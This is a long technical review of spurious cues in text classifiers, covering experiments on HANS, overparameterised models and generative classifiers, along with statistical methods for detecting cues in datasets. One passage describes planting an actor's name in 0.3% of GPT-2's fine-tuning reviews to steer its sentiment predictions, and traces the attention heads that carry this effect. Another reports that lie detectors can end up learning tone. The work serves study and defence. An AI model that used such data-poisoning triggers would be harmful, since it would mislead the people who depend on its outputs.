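Pretrained models did better than models trained from scratch on tests such as HANS, and a common explanation was that pretraining had exposed them to more varied language. Tu and colleagues suspected that pretrained models were instead learning more from the few training examples in which the cue fails. To test this, they removed non-entailed examples from the MultiNLI training data, starting with those that shared the most words with their premise. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, and once 6.4% of the data was gone, most pretrained models did little better than guessing. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop. Since 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 examples, the models had probably learned from examples with high but incomplete overlap as well as from the 727 with complete overlap.

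Size and pretraining helped much more on HANS than on PAWS-QQP, a test made of question pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped:

| Model | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1% | 42.6% |
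| RoBERTa-large | 77.1% | 39.5% |

The Quora data may contain too few exceptions for such a hard task. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, the models all quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS-QQP. HANS sentences come from a handful of templates and average 9 words, while PAWS-QQP questions average 21.

Exceptions also take longer to learn, as expected from the arithmetic above. BERT's accuracy on held-out MultiNLI examples levelled off after about five passes through the training data, but its accuracy on high-overlap exceptions kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when average accuracy levels off would therefore stop before the model has finished learning the exceptions. Longer fine-tuning accounts for much of the difference between BERT-base's 62.5% on HANS in these experiments and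 the 53.8% in earlier work.

It is less clear why pretraining makes a model better at using exceptions. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) proposes one explanation. Models trained from scratch tend to learn a simple rule that uses few features, even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. A masked language model such as BERT has already learned to guess hidden words from their context, so it can estimate a spurious word from the surrounding words, which carry the intended signal. A classifier that uses this estimate is indirectly relying on that signal.

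### Does a bigger model memorise the exceptions instead?

Evidence from 2020 also suggested that larger models could be worse. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied overparameterised models, which are larger than they need to be to fit every training example. They trained models on two image tasks, classifying hair colour (correlated with gender) and bird type (correlated with background), and gave each group equal weight. On the hair-colour task, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while large networks had worst-group errors above 60% despite better average accuracy.

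They argued that a large model can memorise exceptions instead of learning a rule that covers them, and that training tends to favour solutions with less memorisation. In one of their simulations, 300 of the 3,000 training points contradict the cue. The cue is almost free of noise, so a model that follows it has to memorise only about 300 points. The intended signal is so noisy that even the best rule based on it gets about 16% of the points wrong, which would leave roughly 480 to memorise. When they balanced the groups or replaced the cue with noise, larger models no longer did worse.

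*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) narrowed this result. With standard training, which gives no extra weight to small groups, larger models did no worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did better on the bird task and MultiNLI. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because Sagawa and colleagues had also found that standard training gives poor worst-group results at every size. The MultiNLI improvement may simply reflect better inference, because Bell and colleagues' audit suggests that that dataset's worst group is hard for reasons other than the negation cue.

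LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that larger pretrained models usually have better worst-group accuracy, but only if the developer also balances the labels suitably. On CivilComments, non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one. When the researchers compensated by showing toxic comments more often or giving them more weight, worst-group accuracy first improved and then collapsed as training went on, so the advice to train for longer does not always hold. They believe the models overfitted to the rarest comments, which appeared repeatedly during training.

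### An actor's name inside GPT-2

Experiments on accuracy show that a model uses a cue, but not how it uses it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*) traced the computation inside GPT-2. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then fine-tuned the model to classify short excerpts from the reviews. In their main setting, 72 of the training reviews (0.3%) contained an inserted name.

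That was enough to change many predictions. Replacing the original names in positive reviews with the "negative" actor's name lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%. In negative reviews, using the "positive" actor's name lowered it from 69.9% to 33.4%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a name, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even when only 0.1% of reviews contained a name, and each name appeared with its usual label only 80% of the time, misleading names lowered accuracy by 4 points.

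Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find which parts of GPT-2 carried the cue's effect. They ran the model on a review with a cue name and on the same review with a random name, then copied one component's output from the second run into the first. If the prediction changed, that component helped carry the effect. In the main route, an early layer added information to the activations at the name. A few attention heads (components that move information from one word position to another) near the end of the model then sent a signal favouring one label directly to the position where the model gives its answer.

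GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the activations at a name cannot depend on anything that comes after it. If a review names an actor and then says that the viewer fell asleep, the name's influence on the prediction does not take the second part into account. Recognizing a name also takes only a short computation, whereas judging the whole review requires combining evidence from many words. This may partly explain why a classifier so easily learns to use a name from a few dozen examples.

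Switching off the responsible heads cut the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than 1 point. The route that Eshuijs and colleagues identified explains only part of the name's effect. Copying only the route's activations from a run with the "negative" actor reproduced 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. They studied one kind of cue in one small model, and cues spread over a whole text, such as tone, may not have such a compact route.

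### Would a generative classifier avoid the problem?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the text given each label. For a review, it might compute this probability for the positive label and the negative label, then choose the label that makes the text more probable. Some researchers have argued, mostly from evidence on images, that generative classifiers should rely less on shortcuts because they have to account for the whole text and not just the most convenient cue.

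Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite in text. They first compared small networks of nearly equal size on artificial data in which a cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative network did worse on the groups in which the cue was misleading. Adding irrelevant features brought its performance close to chance, while the discriminative network's performance fell only slightly. They argue that this happens because a generative model has to represent everything that goes with a label, including the cue, while a discriminative model can ignore what it does not need. The two kinds of model would give the same answers if both estimated their probabilities exactly, so the difference can only come from errors in those estimates.

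In a second experiment, a language model rewrote film-review sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English, mostly using slang for positive sentences and Shakespearean English for negative ones. When 90% of the training sentences followed this pairing, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and near zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2. Kasa and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both, but that figure cannot come from the same test, where they assigned styles at random. With four equal groups and one of them near zero, overall accuracy could not exceed about 75%. The 90% figure does match what a model that used only style would score on data with the original pairing.

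On CivilComments, pretrained BERT reached a worst-group accuracy of 44.8%, and the generative GPT-2 reached 32.8%. The smallest generative model scored 0% on its worst group, which Kasa and colleagues describe as a complete failure on the hardest demographic group. Its other scores exactly match those of a model that labels every comment non-toxic, so the zero is not evidence that it relied on identity terms. When they trained GPT-2 to predict the text followed by its label, then used it to predict only the label, it usually did better than the purely generative version. These language experiments use a single random seed, and BERT and GPT-2 differ in more than the kind of classifier, so the results on artificial data are stronger evidence. The largest models have about 137 million parameters.

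### Which of two properties wins?

An experiment from August 2026 tested which property a classifier learns when two properties predict the label equally well. In one case, the training data consisted of Spanish texts with computer code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y, so both the language and the presence of code predicted the label perfectly. The test used Spanish prose and English texts with code. A classifier that had learned the language would label the Spanish prose X, while one that had learned to recognise code would label it Y. The fine-tuned model had learned the language.

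The researcher repeated the contest with 37 properties, including tone, the use of "you", all capitals, a planted nonsense word, harmful advice and lying. One language model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both labels, and another checked that each passage had the intended properties. This gave 663 usable pairs of properties. The two properties in a pair can coincide in two ways (confident texts can be happy or sad, for instance), so there were 1,326 contests. In the main experiments, the researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and separately trained linear probes on its activations, averaged over each passage.

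The result of each contest is the average log-odds in favour of property A over property B on the two kinds of text that were absent from training. The researcher then looked for one strength number s for each property, such that

result(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

The difference between two players' chess ratings similarly predicts the result of their game. To test the scheme, the researcher repeatedly left out one pair, calculated the strengths from all the others and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes, while text length predicted the winner 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The properties in each missing pair had already appeared in many other pairs, so the test does not show that the strength of an untested property can be predicted.

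Leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) and language were among the strongest properties, while lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A developer who wants to detect lies, but whose examples of lying also differ in tone, may therefore get a tone detector. In one test, a classifier trained on false emotional texts and truthful unemotional ones gave an unemotional passage the same label as the truthful texts, even though every sentence in it was false.

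For probes, there is a simple explanation of strength. Let d_A be the average change in the activations when property A switches from one value to the other, and d_B the same for property B. In training, the two switch together, so the classes differ by d_A + d_B, and a simple probe measures how far a text lies along that direction. For a text with the X value of A and the Y value of B, the position relative to the midpoint is ½(d_A − d_B), and the probe's score is

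½(d_A − d_B)·(d_A + d_B) = ½(|d_A|² − |d_B|²)

In the earlier arithmetic, a cue twice as large contributed four times as much, so the probe follows whichever property changes the activations more. The probes' measured strengths fit this account well.

This explanation fits fine-tuning less well, because training changes the activations. Planted words and phrases influenced the fine-tuned model much more than their effect on the original activations would suggest. Which property the model learned could also depend on how the two were paired. After training on confident happy texts and hesitant sad ones, the model learned mood, but after training on confident sad texts and hesitant happy ones, it learned confidence. The researcher could not explain why. When two properties were almost equally strong, the model learned neither in about 40% of fine-tuning runs and gave nearly every text the same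 label.

Naming the intended property in the prompt, for example by telling the model to classify by the density of specific numbers and ignore everything else, usually moved a fine-tuned model towards that property. It hardly moved the probes, even though they processed the same instruction. The instruction evidently changed the model's answer more than its representation of the passage. Similarly, exaggerating the weaker property shifted the log-odds by an average of 3.7 for fine-tuning but only 0.2 for probes. For comparison, clear contests were decided by 5 to 30.

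Contradicting examples helped both methods, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. Tu and colleagues likewise found that a few hundred exceptions among hundreds of thousands of examples had a large effect. In another version, the researcher added a complete third kind of text, such as English texts with code, and labelled it by the weaker property. The classifier then handled the remaining kind correctly in 69% of cases, but failed systematically when the two properties differed greatly in strength. Most of these failures involved lying and similar behaviours.

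The researcher reports that an AI system carried out most of the experiments to human designs, and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher rates the work as slightly less rigorous than an interim report from a research training programme, thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, and gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The largest worry is the machine-written passages, because the researcher read only a sample of them. The design is also deliberately extreme, since in most real datasets the cue sometimes doesn't match the label.

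### Larger models fine-tuned on flawed data

The strength rankings changed little with model size. For probes, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's ranking was almost identical to those of four other models, including one with 32 billion parameters (rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99). For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. In a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters, all the safety-related properties became stronger, especially harmfulness, but most stayed near the bottom of the ranking. Naming the property also worked better at that size, even for lying. Scale may therefore help more with following an instruction about what to classify than with inferring it from ambiguous examples.

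Model size made no clear difference with the cues that Zhou and colleagues inserted either. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a subtler cue, sentence structure. They fine-tuned three sizes of the OLMo-2 language model to complete facts, such as the country to which a city belongs. Each kind of fact always appeared in its own grammatical pattern, so the pattern indicated the subject area. They then tested the models on facts written in a pattern from a different area.

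| Model size | Original wording, own pattern | Original wording, another area's pattern | Antonyms in own pattern | Paraphrase, own pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

When the pattern changed, the largest model lost 54 points and the smallest lost 51. All three models still gave the expected answer about nine times in ten when antonyms had replaced key words and the prompt no longer called for that answer. Larger models did much better on paraphrases, but only within the same subject area. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.50 on paraphrases of a pattern from another area.

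The loss partly reflects the way Shaib and colleagues wrote the prompts. They used neutral wording, saying only that one thing is associated with another, to keep out other hints about the subject. A person could be associated with a birthplace, an employer or a religion, so the grammatical pattern was often the best clue to which answer was expected. Using it was reasonable in training, and a prompt in another area's pattern may not have a single right answer. The experiment shows that models of all three sizes can learn such a pattern, but it probably overstates how much they would follow it over the meaning of a clear question.

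### Models that are only prompted

Prompted models, like the two that Wan and colleagues tested, cannot learn a cue from a developer's training data. They can still use cues they learned in their original training, or pick them up from examples in the prompt.

In the feature-strength experiment, putting ambiguous examples in the prompt, without any training, ranked the features partly as fine-tuning did (a correlation of about 0.63). But the preferences were about six times weaker, and the small model could barely do the task this way. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* found that naming the preferred feature did not work well for models without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Explanations, or examples in which the two features pointed to different labels, could work better. Naming a feature therefore seems to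 depend on the model's ability to follow instructions. Developers who can find or write examples that separate the features don't need to rely on that ability.

Shaib and colleagues also tested off-the-shelf models on two classification tasks, the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) and natural language inference (e-SNLI). Both tasks belong to FlanV2, a collection that pairs each task with a fixed set of prompt templates. If a model has tied a task to its usual templates, it should do worse when the prompt has the structure of another. The figures are for prompts in which synonyms replaced some of the template's words:

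| Model | Sentiment, familiar templates | Sentiment, other templates | Inference, familiar templates | Inference, other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

Only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on these datasets, so Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative. They suspect that Llama-4 had memorised answers rather than learned to associate templates with tasks.

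The researchers' definition of familiarity is also a problem. They could not see which templates a model had trained on, so they counted a template as familiar for a given text if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. Swapping in a few synonyms changes a prompt very little, so a model will tend to succeed or fail on the new version as it did on the original. Any model sensitive to wording would therefore show a gap between familiar and unfamiliar templates, whatever the cause. Some of the test sets also appear to be tiny, since all of Llama-4's sentiment scores on familiar templates are multiples of one sixth.

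The table is therefore better evidence that prompted models are sensitive to the wording of an instruction than that they have learned to associate sentence structure with subject area. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Shaib and colleagues did not test models that reason step by step before they answer. Such models might correct an initial mistake that would remain in a single-step answer, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

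## How can a suspect cue be found in a dataset?

The experiments in the previous section started from cues that researchers had already named, but a developer with a new dataset usually has no list of suspect cues. Reading texts one by one rarely reveals them, because a link between a cue and a label becomes visible only across many examples. The methods below search for such links using only the labelled data. The simplest takes one extra training run, and the most elaborate trains a second classifier to judge individual words.

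### Hiding part of the input

Some tasks concern the relation between two texts, so neither text should reveal the label by itself. A partial-input baseline tests this by training a new classifier from scratch on only a chosen part of each example, then testing it on the same part of the test examples (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*). If the classifier does clearly better than always choosing the most common label, that part contains a cue.

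The hypothesis-only classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on SNLI was a baseline of this kind. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran one on ten inference datasets, and it beat the most common label on six. Five of the ten show the range:

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Accuracy, hypothesis only | Accuracy, most common label |
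|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| SPR | Software filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Software replaced words in the premise | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | Software replaced a pronoun with a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Because a high score does not identify the cue, Poliak and colleagues then looked for it. In FN+, poor word replacements had produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", most of which were labelled "not entailed". Among hypotheses that the classifier labelled correctly, 88% of 50 entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that were not entailed. In SPR, many hypotheses state that something was sentient, which is true of experts and false of a campaign regardless of the premise. A classifier that uses this cue relies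 on a fact about the world, which should hold in other datasets too.

A low score is even harder to interpret. A typical DPR hypothesis is "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", and its premise is the same sentence with "they" in place of the second "dogs". The hypothesis contains nearly everything a reader needs, yet the baseline did no better than guessing. The best published result on DPR at the time was 49.5%, so the classifier was probably too weak for the task, and its failure is weak evidence about whether the data contains cues.

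Feng and colleagues add a more general objection: some patterns are visible only when both parts of the input are present. They describe a dataset in which every premise contains one of three code words (A, C or E) and every hypothesis contains one of three others (B, D or F). The pair of code words gives away the label:

| Premise contains | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
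|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with each label, so a classifier that sees only one of the two sentences can do no better than chance. Given both sentences, it can label every example correctly from the code words alone.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which removed 15% of the errors. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the noun "camera" switched the classifier's answer from entailment to the correct one, contradiction. Feng and colleagues call such patterns artifacts because the noun looks useless to a person. That is debatable here, since people in front of a camera do tend to smile,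 but an ordinary hypothesis-only baseline would miss the pattern whether or not it is an artifact.

### A general recipe for a surface probe

A film review has no second part to hide. A developer can instead hide the words and keep only properties such as length and punctuation, as in the 27-feature probe that Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran on detector datasets. The recipe has five steps:

1. List properties that a program can compute without any information about meaning.
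2. Put them on a common scale and fit a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression.
3. Score it on held-out texts, keeping texts that belong together, such as two answers to one question, on the same side of every split.
4. Shuffle the labels many times and repeat the test to see what scores chance produces.
5. If the real score is higher, measure the AUROC of each property alone, then refit the classifier without single properties and without groups of related ones.

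Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, applied this approach to TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Its two-choice version pairs a true answer with a false one for each of 790 questions. Their probe used only six properties of each answer, without the question: the number of negation words, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, word count, average word length and type-token ratio. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715.

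Refitting showed that most of the predictive information came from negation. The AUROC fell to 0.641 without the negation count and barely changed without the flag for an opening negation, but removing both lowered it to 0.592. The flag is therefore informative, but the count supplies the same information when only the flag is removed. Dropping one property at a time can make two overlapping properties both look unimportant.

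Whether negation is spurious here is a matter of judgement, since the true answer to a question about a misconception often must deny something. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, an answer's form should not be such a strong clue to whether it is true. They also had a language model write true and false answers to 131 questions on neutral factual topics, without telling it about the six properties. The probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 59.5% on these pairs, so the cues seem to have weakened but not reversed.

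Length was a much stronger cue in HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting invented answers. The false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, and the six-property probe reached an AUROC of 0.973. The probe reached only 0.591 on SNLI, although a classifier that sees the words of the hypothesis does far better. So a low score rules out only cues that the listed properties can express. A developer can ask a language model to suggest more properties, as Ravuru and Srivastava did.

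A probe's score is most informative when compared with the score of the system the benchmark is meant to test. In *CrisisFake* (2026), a dataset of human and AI-written social media posts about disasters, a probe using seven surface features reached an AUROC of 0.784, while the main detector reached 0.733. The feature with the largest weight was a bare retweet marker. After the researchers removed the surface cues they had identified, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.594, so it lost 60% of its advantage over guessing.

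Another way to find suspect cues is to test whether records of how a dataset was built predict its labels. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.995 for a classifier given only fields such as the source dataset, the scenario type and the template family. A classifier of the dialogues would not see those fields, but since they predict the label so well, any trace that a source or template leaves in the wording is a potential cue. A classifier using only words and word pairs scored above 0.92.

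### Pointwise mutual information

Word statistics show which words go with a label. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word w and a label c occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] = log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]

Here p(c | w) is the share of texts with the word w that have the label c, and p(c) is the share of all texts that have that label. PMI is zero if the word carries no information about the label, and positive if the label is more common in texts with the word than in all texts.

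In a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, a word that occurs in 400 texts, 240 of them positive, has a pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the positive label of ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.18. A misspelling that occurs only once, in a positive text, has a PMI of ln(1/0.50) = 0.69. It would rank higher than the word, although one text is no evidence of a pattern.

Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to every count before calculating PMI. The common word's positive share then becomes 340/600, or 57%, and the misspelling's becomes 101/201, or just over 50%, so the common word correctly ranks higher. The 100 is arbitrary, and a different number would give a different ranking. PMI is still convenient for comparing datasets. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian inference dataset, all three words with the highest PMI for contradiction were negations in the examples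 that lay people wrote, compared with one of the three in the examples that experts wrote.

### The z-statistic

Gardner and colleagues use a significance test, which accounts for how often a word occurs. Suppose that a word has no link to the label, and let p₀ be the label's share of the data, which is 0.5 with two balanced classes. Among n texts that contain the word, the number with the label then follows a binomial distribution with mean np₀ and variance np₀(1 − p₀). Dividing the number by n gives the observed share p̂, which has mean p₀ and variance p₀(1 − p₀)/n. The z-statistic is the distance of p̂ from p₀ in standard deviations:

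z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

For the word that appears in 400 texts, the standard deviation is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so z = (0.60 − 0.50)/0.025 = 4. If the word had no link to the label, a z of 4 or more would occur about 3 times in 100,000.

That result seems conclusive if only one word is tested, but not if a whole vocabulary is. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI. Even if none were linked to the label, a 1% significance level would flag about 280 of them, and roughly one would reach z = 4 by chance. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from z = 2.3 to about 5.0. The example word would fail the corrected test in a vocabulary of that size, but would pass if a developer tested only 300 words chosen in advance.

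With the stricter threshold, a word in 100 texts needs a positive share of about 75% to stand out, while a word in 10,000 texts needs only 52.5%. A high z is therefore strong evidence that a link exists, but the link may be weak, so a developer should also check p̂ to see how strong it is. The formula assumes that the n cases are independent. Gardner and colleagues counted every appearance of a word separately, which overstates the evidence when a word recurs within a text. Counting each text once avoids that problem, although duplicate texts or many texts by one author would still inflate z.

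A high z also does not make a word spurious in the ordinary sense. When Gardner and colleagues applied the test to grammar, they found that the pair "have" and "of" predicts what a phrase attaches to. That link is close to a rule of English, and they do not count it as an artifact.

### Checking the sign in a second domain

To look for a reversal, a developer calculates z for the same word in another domain. Suppose 150 of the 400 texts containing it there are positive. Then z = (0.375 − 0.50)/0.025 = −5, so the word is associated with the negative label in that domain. Since the two standard deviations are equal, the difference between the domains is (4 − (−5))/√2, or 6.4 standard deviations, which would be significant even if the developer tested 28,000 words.

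Pooling the domains would hide the reversal. Of the 800 texts that contain the word in the two domains, 390 are positive, which gives z = −0.7, so the word looks harmless. The calculation has to be done separately for each domain, using that domain's own label balance. If only 30% of the texts in the second domain were positive, then 37.5% would be more than expected, and z would be +3.3. The word would still be a positive cue there, even though most texts that contain it are negative.

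For a continuous cue such as length, the developer calculates AUROC instead of z in each domain, using the cue's raw value as the score and always treating the same class as positive. An AUROC above 0.5 in one domain and below 0.5 in another indicates a reversal.

Keeping the direction fixed is essential. Voznyuk and Grabovoy report how well length separates human from machine texts, but their figures do not show which class is longer. The figure is above 0.5 for the M4 peer reviews, where the human texts are longer, and also for the GPABench2 abstracts, where the machine texts are. Subtracting a figure from 1 where the median machine text is longer gives the AUROC of the rule "longer means human":

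| Collection | Reported AUROC of length | AUROC of "longer means human" |
|---|---|---|
| M4, peer reviews | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SemEval-2024, peer reviews | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| CHEAT, abstracts | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Small deviations from 0.5 can be noise. When a cue carries no information, the standard deviation of the AUROC is √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)) for m positive and n negative texts. With 200 of each, it is 0.029, so an AUROC of 0.46 would be weak evidence of a cue. The SemEval-2024 figure comes from 4,714 reviews, which puts it almost five standard deviations below 0.5. The check can also miss length as a cue if very short and very long texts are both mostly positive, because the AUROC may then be close to 0.5. To find such a pattern, the developer would have to compare the share of positives in several length bands.

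With many domains and hundreds of features, it helps to start with the domains where classifiers trained elsewhere lose the most performance. El Attar and colleagues tested classifiers on each of ten domains, comparing those trained on that domain with those trained on the other nine. Macro-F1 was 0.90 on average for the first group and 0.80 for the second. It fell from 0.93 to 0.70 on ROCStories, a set of short stories, and rose slightly on scientific writing. A large loss can also occur when features only weaken, so each feature still has to be checked for reversal.

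### Training a classifier to judge words

A z-statistic treats "spielberg" and "refreshing" alike if both occur mostly in positive reviews. Wang and Culotta tried to separate such words by estimating what each contributes to the label. For every sentence s that contains a word w, they took up to five words on either side of w and searched for the most similar context in a sentence s* without w. They measured similarity with BERT's representations of the contexts. The estimated treatment effect of the word is the average difference between the labels of the paired sentences:

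τ = (1/N) × Σ (y_s − y_s*)

The labels are +1 and −1, and N is the number of sentences containing w. In one pair, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" came from a negative one, which counts as evidence that "refreshing" matters. In another pair, "under the direction of spielberg" and "under the direction of kevin" both came from positive sentences, which counts as evidence that "spielberg" does not matter.

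The estimate is crude, because the label may depend on words outside the matched context. Nothing in "it's rare to see a movie that" is negative, so its label must depend on the rest of the sentence. A spurious word can also get a large τ. If every sentence with "spielberg" is positive and half of the matched sentences are, τ is 1 − 0 = 1, the same as for a genuine word with the same proportions.

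Wang and Culotta therefore used τ as one of several inputs to a second classifier, which predicts whether a word is spurious. The other inputs include the word's weight in the original classifier and the similarity of the matches. Two people labelled between 113 and 264 words with large weights in each of four datasets. In the model for film reviews, average match similarity had a larger coefficient (1.3) than τ (0.8).

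To test whether a word classifier carries over, they trained it on one dataset and applied it to another with the same task. These are its AUROCs for telling spurious from genuine words:

| Words from | Word classifier trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | 0.823 | 0.726 |
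| Tweets (toxicity) | 0.686 | 0.744 |

Performance was about the same after the transfer, so a developer may be able to label words once and reuse the result. With so few words, differences of a few points could be due to chance. In the paper's discussion, the tweets are also the exception, losing about six points, but in its table they gain about six and the Wikipedia comments lose ten. Both transfers stayed within a task, one between sets of reviews and the other between sets of toxic posts.

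An AUROC around 0.7 is too low for deleting words automatically, but it may be high enough for choosing which words a person should check first. Many errors involved genuine words that were too rare to have close matches. Wang and Culotta also removed words from the original classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. On sentences where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, AUROC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. On sentences where it pointed to the right label, AUROC fell by about 20 points.

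The method does not test for reversals. It would probably classify "unpredictable" as genuine, because changing that word often changes the opinion. Only the sign check would detect that the word's sentiment reverses between film and car reviews.

### What these checks miss

The sign check requires labelled texts from a second domain, often many of them. Unlabelled texts can show that a word has become rarer or that texts have become longer, but not which label the cue now goes with. If the proportion of texts containing a word that are positive has dropped to 37.5% in the second domain, a developer needs about 144 texts containing the word to expect z = −3. If the word occurs in 2% of texts, the developer has to label about 7,200 texts to find that many. Checking length requires far fewer labelled texts because every text has a length.

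A second domain also helps only if the cue behaves differently there, so domains with different origins make a better test than a larger number of related ones. In the arXiv abstracts from M4, SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025, line breaks are associated with human authorship. These three collections share much of their data and its formatting, so their agreement is close to a single observation and is weak evidence that the cue is stable. In the IDMGSP introductions, which come from another source, line breaks are associated with machine text.

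A correlation between a cue and a label in the data does not show that a trained model relies on the cue, so even a cue that reverses between domains may do no harm. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this point about partial-input baselines, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy make it about their own probe. For example, DeBERTa cannot use the line breaks in the arXiv abstracts because its tokenizer removes them.

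## How can one show that a trained classifier relies on a cue?

A classifier relies on a cue if its predictions change when the cue changes and the correct label does not. The simplest test is to look for signs of this in existing examples. In MultiNLI, the word "never" in a hypothesis is correlated with the contradiction label. A developer can take the pairs that are not contradictions and compare how often the classifier wrongly labels them as contradictions with and without "never" in the hypothesis. A higher error rate with "never" suggests that the classifier relies on the word.

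The comparison can mislead because the two sets of pairs may differ in other ways. Suppose a classifier ignores "never" but wrongly predicts contradiction for 30% of the non-contradictions whose hypothesis shares few words with the premise, and for 10% of the rest. If 70% of the non-contradictions with "never" have low overlap, compared with 30% of those without it, the error rates are 24% and 16%. With 1,000 pairs in each set, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors.

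Ravuru and Srivastava use this test as a first screen in UNMASK, their procedure for finding and verifying cues. All ten cues they had selected from MultiNLI passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. When they then removed the cues from the texts and measured the effect, they confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

### Proposing cues as rules

UNMASK first uses a language model, GPT-4o, to read 5,000 training examples without their labels, 40 at a time. For each batch, GPT-4o proposes up to five surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One rule returns true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. Researchers can run such a rule on a whole dataset and always get the same answer, whereas a language model's answers can vary when it is asked whether a pattern is present.

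On MultiNLI this produced 625 rules. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each rule matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Ravuru and Srivastava then discarded broken rules and near-duplicates, leaving 172.

They then split the examples 70/30 and tested every rule against each of the three labels in the larger part, for a total of 516 tests. Because there were so many tests, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, to keep false discoveries to 5% of the accepted links on average. A link also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and had to pass again in the smaller part.

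The odds ratio is the odds of the label among examples with the cue, divided by the odds among examples without it. For instance, 53% of hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, compared with roughly 28% of the rest, so the odds ratio is (0.53/0.47) / (0.28/0.72), or about 2.9. The ten rules selected had the best combined scores for odds ratio, precision (how often the label is present when the cue is) and coverage (how often the cue is present when the label is).

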